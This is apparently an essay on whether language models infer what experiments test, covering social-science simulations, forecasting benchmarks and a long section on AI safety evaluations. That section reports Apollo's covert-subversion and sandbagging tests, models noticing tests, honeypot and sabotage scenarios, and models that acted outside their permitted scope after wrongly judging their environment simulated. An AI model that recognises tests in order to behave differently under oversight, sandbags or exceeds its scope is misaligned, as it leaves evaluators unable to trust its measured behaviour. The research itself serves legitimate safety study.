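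Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, point out that people recall research too. They cite a 1991 study by John Carter and Michael Irons in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that game theory predicts. Language models differ from people in how much research they have seen, since a model may have read about nearly every well-known experiment in social science.

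### How reliable the 65.2% figure is

The auditors asked a leading question and included no ordinary requests for comparison, so nobody knows how often the models would find an experiment where there was none. They also didn't measure how often an answer would pass by luck, which they could have done by asking the judges to compare each answer with the purpose of a different study from the same category. Several of the opinion studies are about polarisation, for example, so a model that answered "polarisation" to every opinion prompt would sometimes pass without understanding the prompt.

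The judging is harder to assess because the PIMMUR auditors don't name the three judging models, publish their instructions, or report a comparison with human judges for this task. They did check other uses of models against people. The models' majority vote on whether a paper belonged in the audit matched the human decision for 97 of 100 records. Agreement was much weaker on whether a prompt contained steering. In a sample of 33 simulations, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 across the six models, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

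Judging whether an answer captures a study's intent requires an opinion about what a prompt reveals, as judging steering does, so it seems more like that task than like sorting papers. Lenient judges could inflate the measured recognition rate considerably, and strict judges would lower it. If lenient judges accepted every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a true rate of 56.5% would appear as 65.2%.

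Some categories raise doubts about what counted as correct. The auditors describe open-ended agent societies as simulations that researchers run to see what emerges, without specifying a phenomenon in advance. These simulations have no target for a model to name, so the 25% rate there is hardly a failure of recognition. Another category contains psychological tests of single agents and checks on how human their behaviour looks. The auditors say these don't target a social phenomenon, yet the judges passed 49% of the answers. Perhaps they accepted answers such as "this is a values questionnaire", which would describe the test fairly but wouldn't state a hypothesis.

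The missing prompts also add some uncertainty. The auditors argue that studies probably lack the design features they don't report, so the true rates of compliance with all six principles should be lower than the published ones. This makes sense for a feature like agent memory, which a paper would normally mention. It is less convincing for recognition, because not publishing a prompt gives little indication of how transparent it is.

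The auditors also conclude that recognition is becoming more common as models improve. Their earlier pilot tested 39 papers on five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude-4, and found an average recognition rate of 50.8%. The full audit's average is 14 percentage points higher, but it used different papers as well as different models. Recognition in the full audit ranges from 48% to 84% across the five broad categories, so a different mix of studies could change the average even if the models stayed the same. The choice of models could also affect it, since the six current models differ by up to 12 points on the same prompts, and the pilot included a Llama model but none from DeepSeek or Kimi. Running the older models on the new prompts would show how much of the rise is due to the models. It is reasonable to expect newer models to recognise more, but the current comparison doesn't show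 how much more.

Most of the models in the audit are not the ones used in the original studies. At least four of the six came out after May 2026, when the search window for papers closed. The audit therefore shows what a researcher should expect when running these prompts on current models, but it can't show that the agents in a 2024 simulation had identified the experiment.

The auditors sometimes overlook this gap. They say that all six models identified the purpose of the balance-theory experiment and that this recognition biased the agents' behaviour. However, the agents in their own re-run were copies of Llama-3-70B, which they hadn't tested for recognition. Their one piece of direct evidence is that these agents frequently invoked Heider's theory in their reasoning while deciding whom to like. These mentions are more relevant than a guess another model gives when asked, because the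 participants made them spontaneously, but the auditors don't report how many there were.

### The naming-game dispute

A disagreement about one experiment shows more clearly what recognition can miss. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. Over many rounds, they paired the agents at random and asked each to pick a name, such as F or J, from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the pair's names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw only the history of their own rounds, yet the whole population usually settled on one name. The researchers presented this as a convention that had emerged spontaneously.

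Barrie and Törnberg suspect a more ordinary explanation. After each match, the simulation's code cuts an agent's list down to the name that worked, which makes later matches more likely whichever model is used. They also suspect data leakage, meaning that the material was in the models' training data. The scientific literature describes how people and simple programs settle on conventions, and a model trained on it might reproduce the result without any self-organisation. The simulation would produce the same data in either case.

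The researchers showed 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, to find out what the models knew about it. They asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 marked the answers and quoted a passage to justify each mark, and the researchers checked every mark against its passage by hand. Most models identified a coordination game, which rewards players for making the same choice, and most said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would converge.

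The human check makes these marks more trustworthy than those in the PIMMUR audit, but the questions were at least as leading. Asking how a game will converge globally suggests that it will. The marking scheme also gave credit for predicting convergence on a "unique global equilibrium" without requiring answers to specify who would converge, a flaw that proved important.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, noticed that the models were referring only to the two players. GPT-4.1, for example, had described players who search for a common choice and then stick to it for the remaining rounds. The researchers therefore asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. The models answered that it was a single player all 40 times. The eight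 included Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 models, two of the families used in the original experiment.

The prompt describes a partnership game with "Player 2" and, as the researchers intended, doesn't mention a population. The models read it correctly and identified the kind of game, but they misunderstood what the study was measuring. Two players who earn points for agreeing will obviously try to agree. The hypothesis was that a large group would settle on one name even though each member meets one partner at a time and nobody sees the whole group. The models' prediction that everyone would converge on one choice sounds like this outcome, but by "everyone" they meant only the two players.

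A recognition test could easily miss this. If its judges accepted "coordination game" as the phenomenon, they would conclude that the models had identified the purpose of the naming game. The PIMMUR auditors cite Barrie and Törnberg's finding as evidence that models are aware of experiments.

The models may have understood the experiment better than their 40 answers suggest. They had to choose between one player and a population, and the phrase "Player 2" in the prompt made the first answer almost inevitable. Asking what the researchers hoped to learn might have revealed more. GPT-4.1 had already compared the game to the way conventions emerge in societies, which is close to the real topic. Some of the more capable models also noted that the best strategy would be different in a population, though they didn't think they were in one.

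Both teams also questioned the models before the first round. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention that several people in an earlier laboratory version of the game guessed at some point that their partner was changing. A model could guess the same when "Player 2" abandons a name that worked in the previous round. What models infer in the middle of the game remains untested.

The reply also argues that the models can't have been following the strategy they described. Suppose agents A and B match on F, while C and D match on J. If all four stick to their successful names, as GPT-4.1 recommended, A and C will fail whenever they meet, and the group will never agree. Since the populations did converge, some agents must have given up names that had worked for them.

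This rules out a rigid version of the strategy, but a model could still follow a flexible one, repeating a name after a success and reconsidering after a failure. Someone who knew about coordination games might do the same. The models didn't describe this rule, probably because they answered as if they had a single partner who would have no reason to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may lead a model to repeat a successful name, but they regard this as a natural response to the payoffs that doesn't threaten their conclusions.

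They also chose the naming game partly because it has no right answer to remember. F and J are equally good, so an agent can't work out which name to choose from the fact that groups form conventions. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, people's behaviour is well documented. When they informally tested models on that game in early 2024, most of the models, when asked, attributed their choices to the existing literature. This fits the 95% recognition rate for bargaining games, although the tests weren't systematic and a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. Having no right answer prevents a model from predicting which name will win, but Barrie and Törnberg's complaint is that it might still predict that the group will settle on one.

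The reply is strongest on the results that go beyond convergence:

- **Collective bias.** Populations settled on some names more often than others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. The strength and direction of the bias varied between models.
- **Committed minorities.** A small group of agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention.
- **Spontaneous switching.** Populations of Llama-3.1-70B sometimes abandoned a convention for a different one without any committed agents.

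Knowledge of the literature doesn't readily explain these results. No textbook describes a group of Llama models preferring one arbitrary letter to another. Published experiments describe how minorities overturn conventions, but those findings aren't relevant if an agent treats the game as having one opponent. The models also switched names spontaneously, although when questioned they advised keeping a name that works. The rule that shortens the lists can't explain the bias either, since it treats every name alike. Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of naming games, but simple programs that follow it also reach consensus, so consensus alone reveals little about language models.

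Neither side has directly tested whether recognising a game affects a model's behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg show that the models had relevant knowledge and could state it when asked. But they don't compare agents that recognise the game with agents that don't, so they can't show that the knowledge changed any choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, though they concede that this is difficult to test conclusively. They add that in the prisoner's dilemma, probably the most famous game, language models behave neither like typical people nor like players who fully understand the game. This suggests that recognition doesn't dictate behaviour, though it could still have some influence.

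Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a prompt can keep a model from recognizing the experiment. Replacing the names with unusual characters, for instance, would leave the structure of the game intact. They suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, but researchers would then also need to show that it represents something interesting about people.

The naming game suggests an easier method for hypotheses about a group, which is to leave the group out of the prompt. The models knew what sort of game they were playing but didn't infer the population from that. The low recognition rate for crowd movement may have the same cause, though four prompts are too few to tell. This method can't help with the ten-peers prompt, because an agent can't respond to its peers' choices without knowing what they are.

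## What models say safety tests are for

A model can recognise a safety test without knowing what it measures, just as the models in the naming game recognised a coordination game but missed the population. In a typical safety test, researchers put a model in an invented workplace, give it a chance to misbehave and count how often it does. Apollo Research ran several of these tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025. When asked afterwards, the model almost always identified them as tests of alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. But in its reasoning on the tests of covert subversion, it never named the behaviour the researchers were measuring. Some newer models say much more often that they are being tested, but no newer study appears to check whether they are right about what the tests are for.

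### Apollo's tests and its two measures

In Apollo's tests, the model works as an agent, giving commands to a computer and exploring its files. It finds documents showing that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. The covert-subversion tests then measure whether the model secretly works against those people when given the opportunity, for example by interfering with monitoring.

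Another test checks whether a model will deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", by giving wrong answers. The model takes a short multiple-choice exam and discovers that its developers hope it will do badly. If it does too well, they will make it unlearn some of what it knows.

To find spontaneous mentions, Apollo had another language model, the grader, extract any quotes that showed awareness of being tested and then classify each transcript. Apollo compared some of the grader's verdicts with human labels and read the transcripts it flagged, and estimated that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the covert-subversion transcripts. The same instructions produced many false alarms on the underperformance transcripts, because the model is openly taking an exam there and the grader has to separate remarks about the exam from remarks about the hidden test behind it. Apollo wrote new instructions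 for that setting.

Apollo showed a model its own transcript and asked for its best guess, in one sentence, at why the interaction took place. Apollo didn't mention alignment tests in the question, because that would have suggested the answer. A grader then sorted each guess into one of four categories: a test of alignment, a test of capability, some other test or artificial scenario, or a real interaction.

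### Recognising a test but missing what it measures

Sonnet 3.7 sometimes remarked during the covert-subversion tests that the situation was artificial, but Apollo found no transcript in which its chain of thought described the real aim, which was to see whether the model would take a particular subversive action. The model often took the planted memo, which described the developers' goals, to be the test itself, and concluded that somebody wanted to know whether it would keep to its assigned goal. Sometimes it described the memo as an attempt to manipulate it.

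These mistakes are reasonable because one version of each test tells the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so a memo that contradicts the goal looks like a temptation to abandon it. The memo also resembles a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document for a model to obey. But a model that believes it is taking a loyalty test could expect credit for holding to its goal against the developers' wishes, which is close to what the researchers would count as misbehaviour.

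Apollo's results can't show that models understand a test better afterwards than while they are taking it, because the two measures use different standards. In the chain of thought, the researchers looked for the specific behaviour under test. For the elicited guesses, the "alignment" category covered any description of a test of the model's behaviour, alignment, adherence to protocols or resistance to manipulation. "To check whether the AI stays loyal to its goal" would count, although it repeats the mistake Sonnet 3.7 made during the task. The note gives only the share of guesses in this category, not how many named the subversive action.

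If a model is asked after a test what the test was for, it can also use its own behaviour during the test as a clue. Orne avoided this problem by questioning people who had never performed his task.

Sonnet 3.7 did better in the underperformance test. It mentioned the hidden test in up to 33% of runs in one version, and Apollo reports that in those runs it identified exactly what the test was measuring. In one run, it wrote that this seemed to be a test of "whether I would deliberately give wrong answers to avoid a stated consequence". It added that the real test might be whether it followed instructions regardless of the consequence.

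This is good evidence that a model can work out what a safety test measures, but the scoring may exaggerate how reliably it does so. A run didn't count as a mention if the model thought it was taking an ordinary exam. The runs that did count were therefore mostly ones in which the model had already realized it wasn't an ordinary exam, so it is unsurprising that it also understood the test's purpose.

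The purpose of this test is probably also easier to infer. The model has one task, answering the questions, and the document gives it a reason to do that task badly. In a covert-subversion test, an agent can do many things with the files it finds, and nothing shows which one the researchers will count. Strategic games were probably easier to recognise in the PIMMUR audit for the same reason.

GPT-4.5 made a different mistake when Apollo asked it about the underperformance transcripts. It consistently called them a pure test of capabilities, which matched the cover story in the transcripts' opening instructions. Models in general were less likely to recognise these transcripts as alignment tests than the covert-subversion ones, even though Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously mentioned a test most often in the underperformance transcripts. The cover story probably explains the difference, since a model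 asked for the purpose can repeat the one already given instead of inferring another.

### How far to trust the early result

Apollo describes the note as less rigorous than its published papers. Small changes in formatting affected the models' guesses. The researchers presented each transcript in three ways: as text in XML, as text in JSON (both common formats for structured data), and as an earlier part of the same conversation. GPT-4.5 was less likely to call a covert-subversion transcript an alignment test in JSON than in XML, while the original Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the opposite. The main results average over all three formats, and the researchers call them a noisy measure.

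They also asked only about their own tests, so there were no real conversations to reveal false alarms.

Spontaneous mentions, by contrast, can understate awareness. Apollo's grader found mentions in at most 1% of transcripts from models that didn't write a chain of thought, including Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. Yet models usually recognised the covert-subversion tests when asked. They may not have noticed until they were asked, or they may have noticed but had no reason to say so in their answers.

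Researchers can study whether a model recognizes tests by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on its activations. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), probes correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that these evaluations already look artificial to models. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and a probe that separates tests from real use doesn't show what the model thinks a test is for.

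Anthropic has assumed that its models notice more than they mention. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic chose not to report full results for three families of extreme scenarios because the model had clearly stated in many runs that it was in a test. The scenarios within each family were so similar that Anthropic expected the model to be aware in the other runs too. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to models' internals because models may recognize a test without saying so.

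### What newer detection methods count

Later studies define a spontaneous mention more carefully. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which studies models that behave differently under oversight, scores each run 0 for no suspicion, 1 for a hedged or passing suspicion and 2 for an explicit statement that the scenario is a test. The grader ignores remarks about a reviewer who is part of the story, because a model can discuss that reviewer while still believing the story. The researchers also searched the reasoning for phrases such as "not a real user". The model they had trained rarely voiced suspicion by either measure.

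In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the grader answers yes only if a model reasons that the user intends to test it. Recognising that a prompt comes from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, doesn't count, and neither does calling a request harmful, hypothetical or a trick. This criterion comes closer to hypothesis inference because the model has to form a view of the user's purpose, but the model doesn't have to work out what the user is testing.

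Some graders give credit for a theory about a test's purpose. The grader in *Value Leakage* (2026) rates awareness from 1 to 7 and treats reasoning about why a test exists as a sign of deeper awareness. Under such a rule, a model with an elaborate but mistaken theory could score higher than one that correctly says only that this might be a test.

A model can also mention a possible test without believing it is in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In these tests, a model assists with research at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage it. The researchers counted any mention of a possible test or manipulation attempt, even a hypothetical one. They found that models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned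 confidently as if the situation were real.

### How often newer models mention a test

Developers and evaluators now regularly report how often models mention being tested. Recent figures appear in AISI's study, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article about Anthropic's findings. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to agree blindly with the political views it presented, and the model replied, "I think you're testing me".

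| Model | Tests | Rate of mentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's alignment tests | about 13% | Transformer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's sabotage scenarios | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview | AISI's sabotage scenarios | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning | Souly and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 27.7% | OpenAI |
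| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | OpenAI |

The rate depends heavily on the tests and on what counts as a mention. Sonnet 4.5's rate was at least twice as high in AISI's scenarios as in Anthropic's tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate of mentions in tests of whether models exploit loopholes in a task, and describes that rate as a lower bound on awareness.

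Comparing models on the same tests is safer. Apollo's tests suggest that Astra mentions being tested more often than GPT-5.5 does (41.1% against 27.7% at the same reasoning effort). In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 Preview was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real work. So a model that mentions tests less often isn't necessarily worse at recognizing them.

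The system cards for Anthropic's 2026 models also describe rising evaluation awareness. Igor Ivanov notes that Apollo gave this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models did, and that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use.

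Measures of the trend sometimes disagree. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the system card reported that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos, but data from the automated testing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### Newer cases of a misread purpose

Since no newer study appears to score the accuracy of stated purposes, the recent evidence on misreadings consists of scattered cases.

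OpenAI describes a result similar to Apollo's on covert subversion. In OpenAI's test, the model attempts difficult hacking exercises and can also reach a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable decoy system that it has no permission to attack. The test measures whether the model attacks the honeypot. When Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, also reasoned about how the honeypot had been set up.

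Astra's suspicion is understandable, because an impossible exercise would be a good way to tempt a model into cheating. But a model can wonder whether an exercise is impossible without realising that the decoy is the real test. Under OpenAI's instructions for its grader, general awareness of an evaluation doesn't by itself count as awareness of the honeypot. However, the grader looks for signs that awareness of oversight affected the model's behaviour, so its results don't measure whether the model named the purpose correctly.

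A model may also reason about the behaviour a test measures without taking it to be the test's purpose. The Astra system card describes an AISI test of whether the model would attack outside targets during simulated hacking exercises. In a set of runs that were more likely to lead to such attacks, Astra's reasoning always covered which actions were within the scope of the exercise. AISI was testing this, but anybody doing the exercise properly would also have to consider it.

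Souly and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.5 Preview thought their sabotage scenarios were a safety evaluation meant to get it to comply with harmful tasks. The model didn't often say so with conviction. If it had, it would have been right that this was a safety evaluation but wrong about the main purpose, which was to detect sabotage. It might also have concluded that the researchers wanted it to refuse, but they recorded refusals separately from sabotage.

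*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to recording a specific purpose. It counts cases in which a model recognises that a prompt is testing its preferences and then chooses against what the prompt says the grader wants. These cases were rare across successive versions of OpenAI's o3. They were markedly more common in GPT-5.5, but only with one version of the prompt. The count leaves out cases in which a model recognised the purpose and went along with the grader.

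To score accuracy properly, researchers would need to write down the behaviour they are measuring, the outcome they expect and the conduct they approve of, then compare each model's guess with all three.

### When models take real work for a test

Models also suspect a test where there is none. OpenAI examined past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and found evaluation awareness in 0.76% of the original runs. It then had newer models continue the same tasks with simulated responses from the computer. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.6% for Astra. Some of this suspicion may have been justified, since the computer's responses were simulated. But a mix of models had produced the original runs, so the higher rates could also reflect differences between models.

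Even a low rate of false alarms can matter if tests are rare. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's conversations is a test, and that it voices suspicion in 41.1% of tests and 0.76% of real conversations. The share of its suspicions that are wrong is then:

(0.99 × 0.0076) / (0.99 × 0.0076 + 0.01 × 0.411) ≈ 65%

The two rates come from different models and tasks, so this only illustrates why a high rate of mentions in tests doesn't mean a model's suspicions are usually correct.

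Direct questions can produce many more false alarms, depending on their wording. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, tried 162 wordings and found that models' answers were quite sensitive to the choice. A commenter then tried similar questions on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. When asked whether a conversation involved a real user or a test, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of 100 prompts real on all three attempts, and the other six looked as if they might be internal tests. Another wording, in which a supposed auditor explained that some of the conversations might be synthetic evaluations, produced far more false alarms, even for obviously ordinary work.

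Souly and colleagues found that models struggled to tell a simulated coding session from a real one at AISI, even when they saw the two side by side and the tasks were similar. Most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. That score may overstate its ability to spot a simulation, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulations of its own work. Opus 4.5 Preview could have noticed a difference in style between the two models.

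The same models were much better at distinguishing AISI's sabotage scenarios from real coding work. Their reasoning often mentioned that the scenarios were high-stakes and sensitive. This clue is useful when the real sessions are all routine, but it could mislead a model whose real work is also high-stakes. The Astra system card mentions security incidents in which models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

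## Predicting a study's result from its materials

Researchers usually predict effects they have good reason to think are real, so a model that can forecast an experiment's result has much of what it needs to guess the hypothesis. Recent models forecast results well, at least in economics. But when models play the participants, they often produce effects that people don't show.

Forecasting accuracy is indirect evidence of how well a model infers a study's hypothesis, because the result can differ from what the researchers expected. Suppose economists predict that a friendlier reminder letter will make people pay their taxes sooner, and it makes no difference. A model that forecasts no difference gets the result right but misses the hypothesis, while one that forecasts faster payment does the opposite. If the letter had worked, a model that predicts results and a model that infers hypotheses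 would have made the same forecast.

Researchers get predictions from models in two ways. In a direct forecast, they describe the study and ask the model what the effect will be. In a simulation, the model answers as a participant in each condition, and the researchers subtract one condition's average response from the other's. A simulation can produce the right effect even if the model couldn't have forecast it. The Living Library's *Automated social science language models as scientist and subjects* describes a system that proposes social experiments and runs them on simulated people. In its auction experiment, the simulated results closely matched auction theory, but the model's direct forecasts of the final prices were inaccurate.

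### The 2024 benchmark

The best-known simulation study is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments, meaning that the original researchers had published their plans before collecting data. The experiments used nationally representative American samples and included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the study materials, the answer scales and profiles of fictional participants, with details such as age, education, gender and party, and asked it to answer as each person would.

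The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. GPT-4 might have remembered some of the results, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that were unpublished at its training cutoff. The correlation for those was 0.90, so memory is unlikely to explain the accuracy.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three treatments raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is double the real effect. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two in the version of the study published in July 2026. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which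 observe people outside a survey or laboratory.

Human forecasters overestimated effects too. They weren't participants and had no experimenter to please, so exaggeration alone isn't a sign of a demand effect.

Direct forecasts from the same period also did well. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for a group of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covered 276 field experiments rather than one and reported an accuracy of about 78%, according to *The AI interviewer*.

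An accuracy figure like that is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers' hypotheses were right. If 78% were right, a model that always predicted the hypothesized result would also score 78%.

### Forecasts from the models of 2025 and 2026

The most up-to-date test is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave six models the preregistrations and analysis plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and she scored each one only on papers released after its training data ended. Screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could be scored on 862 of those questions, from 21 papers.

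Vivalt measures each error in standard deviations of the outcome, squares it, and averages the squares within each paper and then across papers. The table gives the results for the 862 questions.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predicting the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
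| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's mean squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error comes from the published effects, which are estimates with random error of their own. Where Vivalt could subtract that random error, Astra's mean squared error fell to 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting no effect. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models perform so similarly that their ranking means little.

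The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the published effect 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1.

Leaked results in the training data probably explain little of the models' accuracy. The only results the models reported remembering came from papers that Vivalt had already excluded. After removing the half of the papers that a model forecast best, its forecasts were still better than predicting the average effect. A bigger limitation is that Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that matched those plans, and such studies may be easier to forecast than most.

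Vivalt's models read preregistrations and analysis plans, which usually state the hypotheses or make them obvious by listing the outcomes and comparisons. The models therefore had to judge how well the hypotheses would hold up, but they did not have to infer them. A model that plays a participant sees much less, often only one version of the materials.

### Significant effects where people showed none

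Simulated participants reproduce most published effects but also show many effects that the original participants didn't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate simulations against human data. The largest attempt in the review is by Cui and colleagues, who re-ran 156 published studies in psychology and management with simulated participants. The best model reproduced the direction and significance of 81% of the main effects. But up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people were significant in the simulation, depending on the model.

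A significant result in a simulation is weak evidence that people would show the effect, though slightly better evidence than these figures suggest. Both percentages are maximums and may come from different models, and the first also requires the right direction. Some of the original studies may have had too few participants to detect a real effect. The simulated effect sizes were also somewhat informative, with a correlation of about 0.5 with the human ones.

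Models did worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites figures from Cui and colleagues of 73% to 81% for GPT-4 on main effects, but 46% to 63% on interactions. Interactions are harder both to guess from the materials and to get right by simulating people, so the gap doesn't show which the model was doing.

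A simulation can look realistic and still get treatment effects wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a test of 11 climate messages and exercises. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about as much as those of simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. All three were small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so newer ones may do better. Training on human data may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models'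 predictions for studies outside the training data.

### Why simulated effects are too large or too common

Critics who worry about demand effects would say that the model infers the study's hypothesis and gives answers that support it. Two other explanations don't require the model to infer the hypothesis. It may exaggerate stereotypes about how people behave, or its answers may vary too little.

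The last of these is mostly arithmetic. To decide whether a difference between two groups is significant, researchers compare it with the spread of the answers:

z = difference / (s × √(2/n))

Here s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of participants in each group. A z above about 2 counts as significant. Suppose two groups of 100 differ by a trivial 0.1 points on a rating scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, z is 0.5 and the difference is not significant. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same difference gives a z of 2.4, which is significant.

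A gap in spread of that size is realistic. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate the morality of short scenarios. Ratings of a man who stops his wife from leaving home had a standard deviation of 1.65 among people and 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini. Low variation could account for many of the false positives. It can't enlarge the raw difference between two averages, but it makes that difference look larger if researchers divide it by the standard deviation of the model's own answers.

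Language models exaggerate some stereotypical patterns in human behaviour but not others. Li and Ji found that GPT-4o-mini simulated people whose actions matched their beliefs too closely. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with how much work real participants did to have trees planted. The correlation was 0.39 in the simulation, and 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory that links values to behaviour. A model that overstates this link will predict that a persuasive message changes both belief and behaviour. Hoq and Weninger, however, found that models did not exaggerate partisan bias. People rated political headlines from their own side as more accurate than headlines from the other side, by 0.50 points out of 10. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for Llama 3.2. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a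 writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o lacked biases that people showed and had others of its own.

Some of Li and Ji's other results fit poorly with the idea that models supply the expected outcome. They rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite position. GPT-4o-mini's estimates for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the direction of the new argument, but its estimates for tree planting showed no consistent pattern. If the model were supplying the expected outcome, both sets of estimates should have changed, because the text gives the same hint about what the researchers want in each case. However, the model may have failed to connect the message with the tree-planting task, and three interventions aren't many.

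Models can also miss a change that people find obvious. When Schröder and colleagues changed "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The model seems to have responded to the familiar wording rather than the meaning. For a few other pairs of wordings, though, its rating changed more than people's did.

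### Testing models on failed hypotheses

Studies whose preregistered hypothesis failed can separate these explanations, because the expected outcome differs from the result. The studies should be large enough to make the failure convincing, and their results should have appeared after the model's training data ended. The researcher would give the model only what participants saw, run it in each condition and calculate the simulated effect. The researcher would then ask the model, in a fresh conversation, what result the study's designers expected.

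A simple score could place the simulated effect between the two targets:

w = (m − r) / (h − r)

Here m is the model's effect, r is the effect in people and h is the effect the researchers predicted. w is 0 if the model matched people and 1 if it matched the hypothesis. For example, if the researchers predicted an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, people showed 0.02 and the model showed 0.24, w is about 0.8. All three effects should be in standard deviations of the human answers, so that low variation in the model's answers doesn't inflate m. Many preregistrations give only a predicted direction. For those studies, the effect the researchers designed their sample to detect could serve as a rough h.

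A high w could still mean that the model shares the researchers' mistaken beliefs about people. The test therefore needs some hypotheses that most people would find surprising. To identify them, a separate group could read a plain description of each study and predict the result.

| If the model... | Intuitive hypothesis that failed | Surprising hypothesis that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the expected outcome | Shows the predicted effect | Shows the predicted effect, if it can infer the hypothesis |
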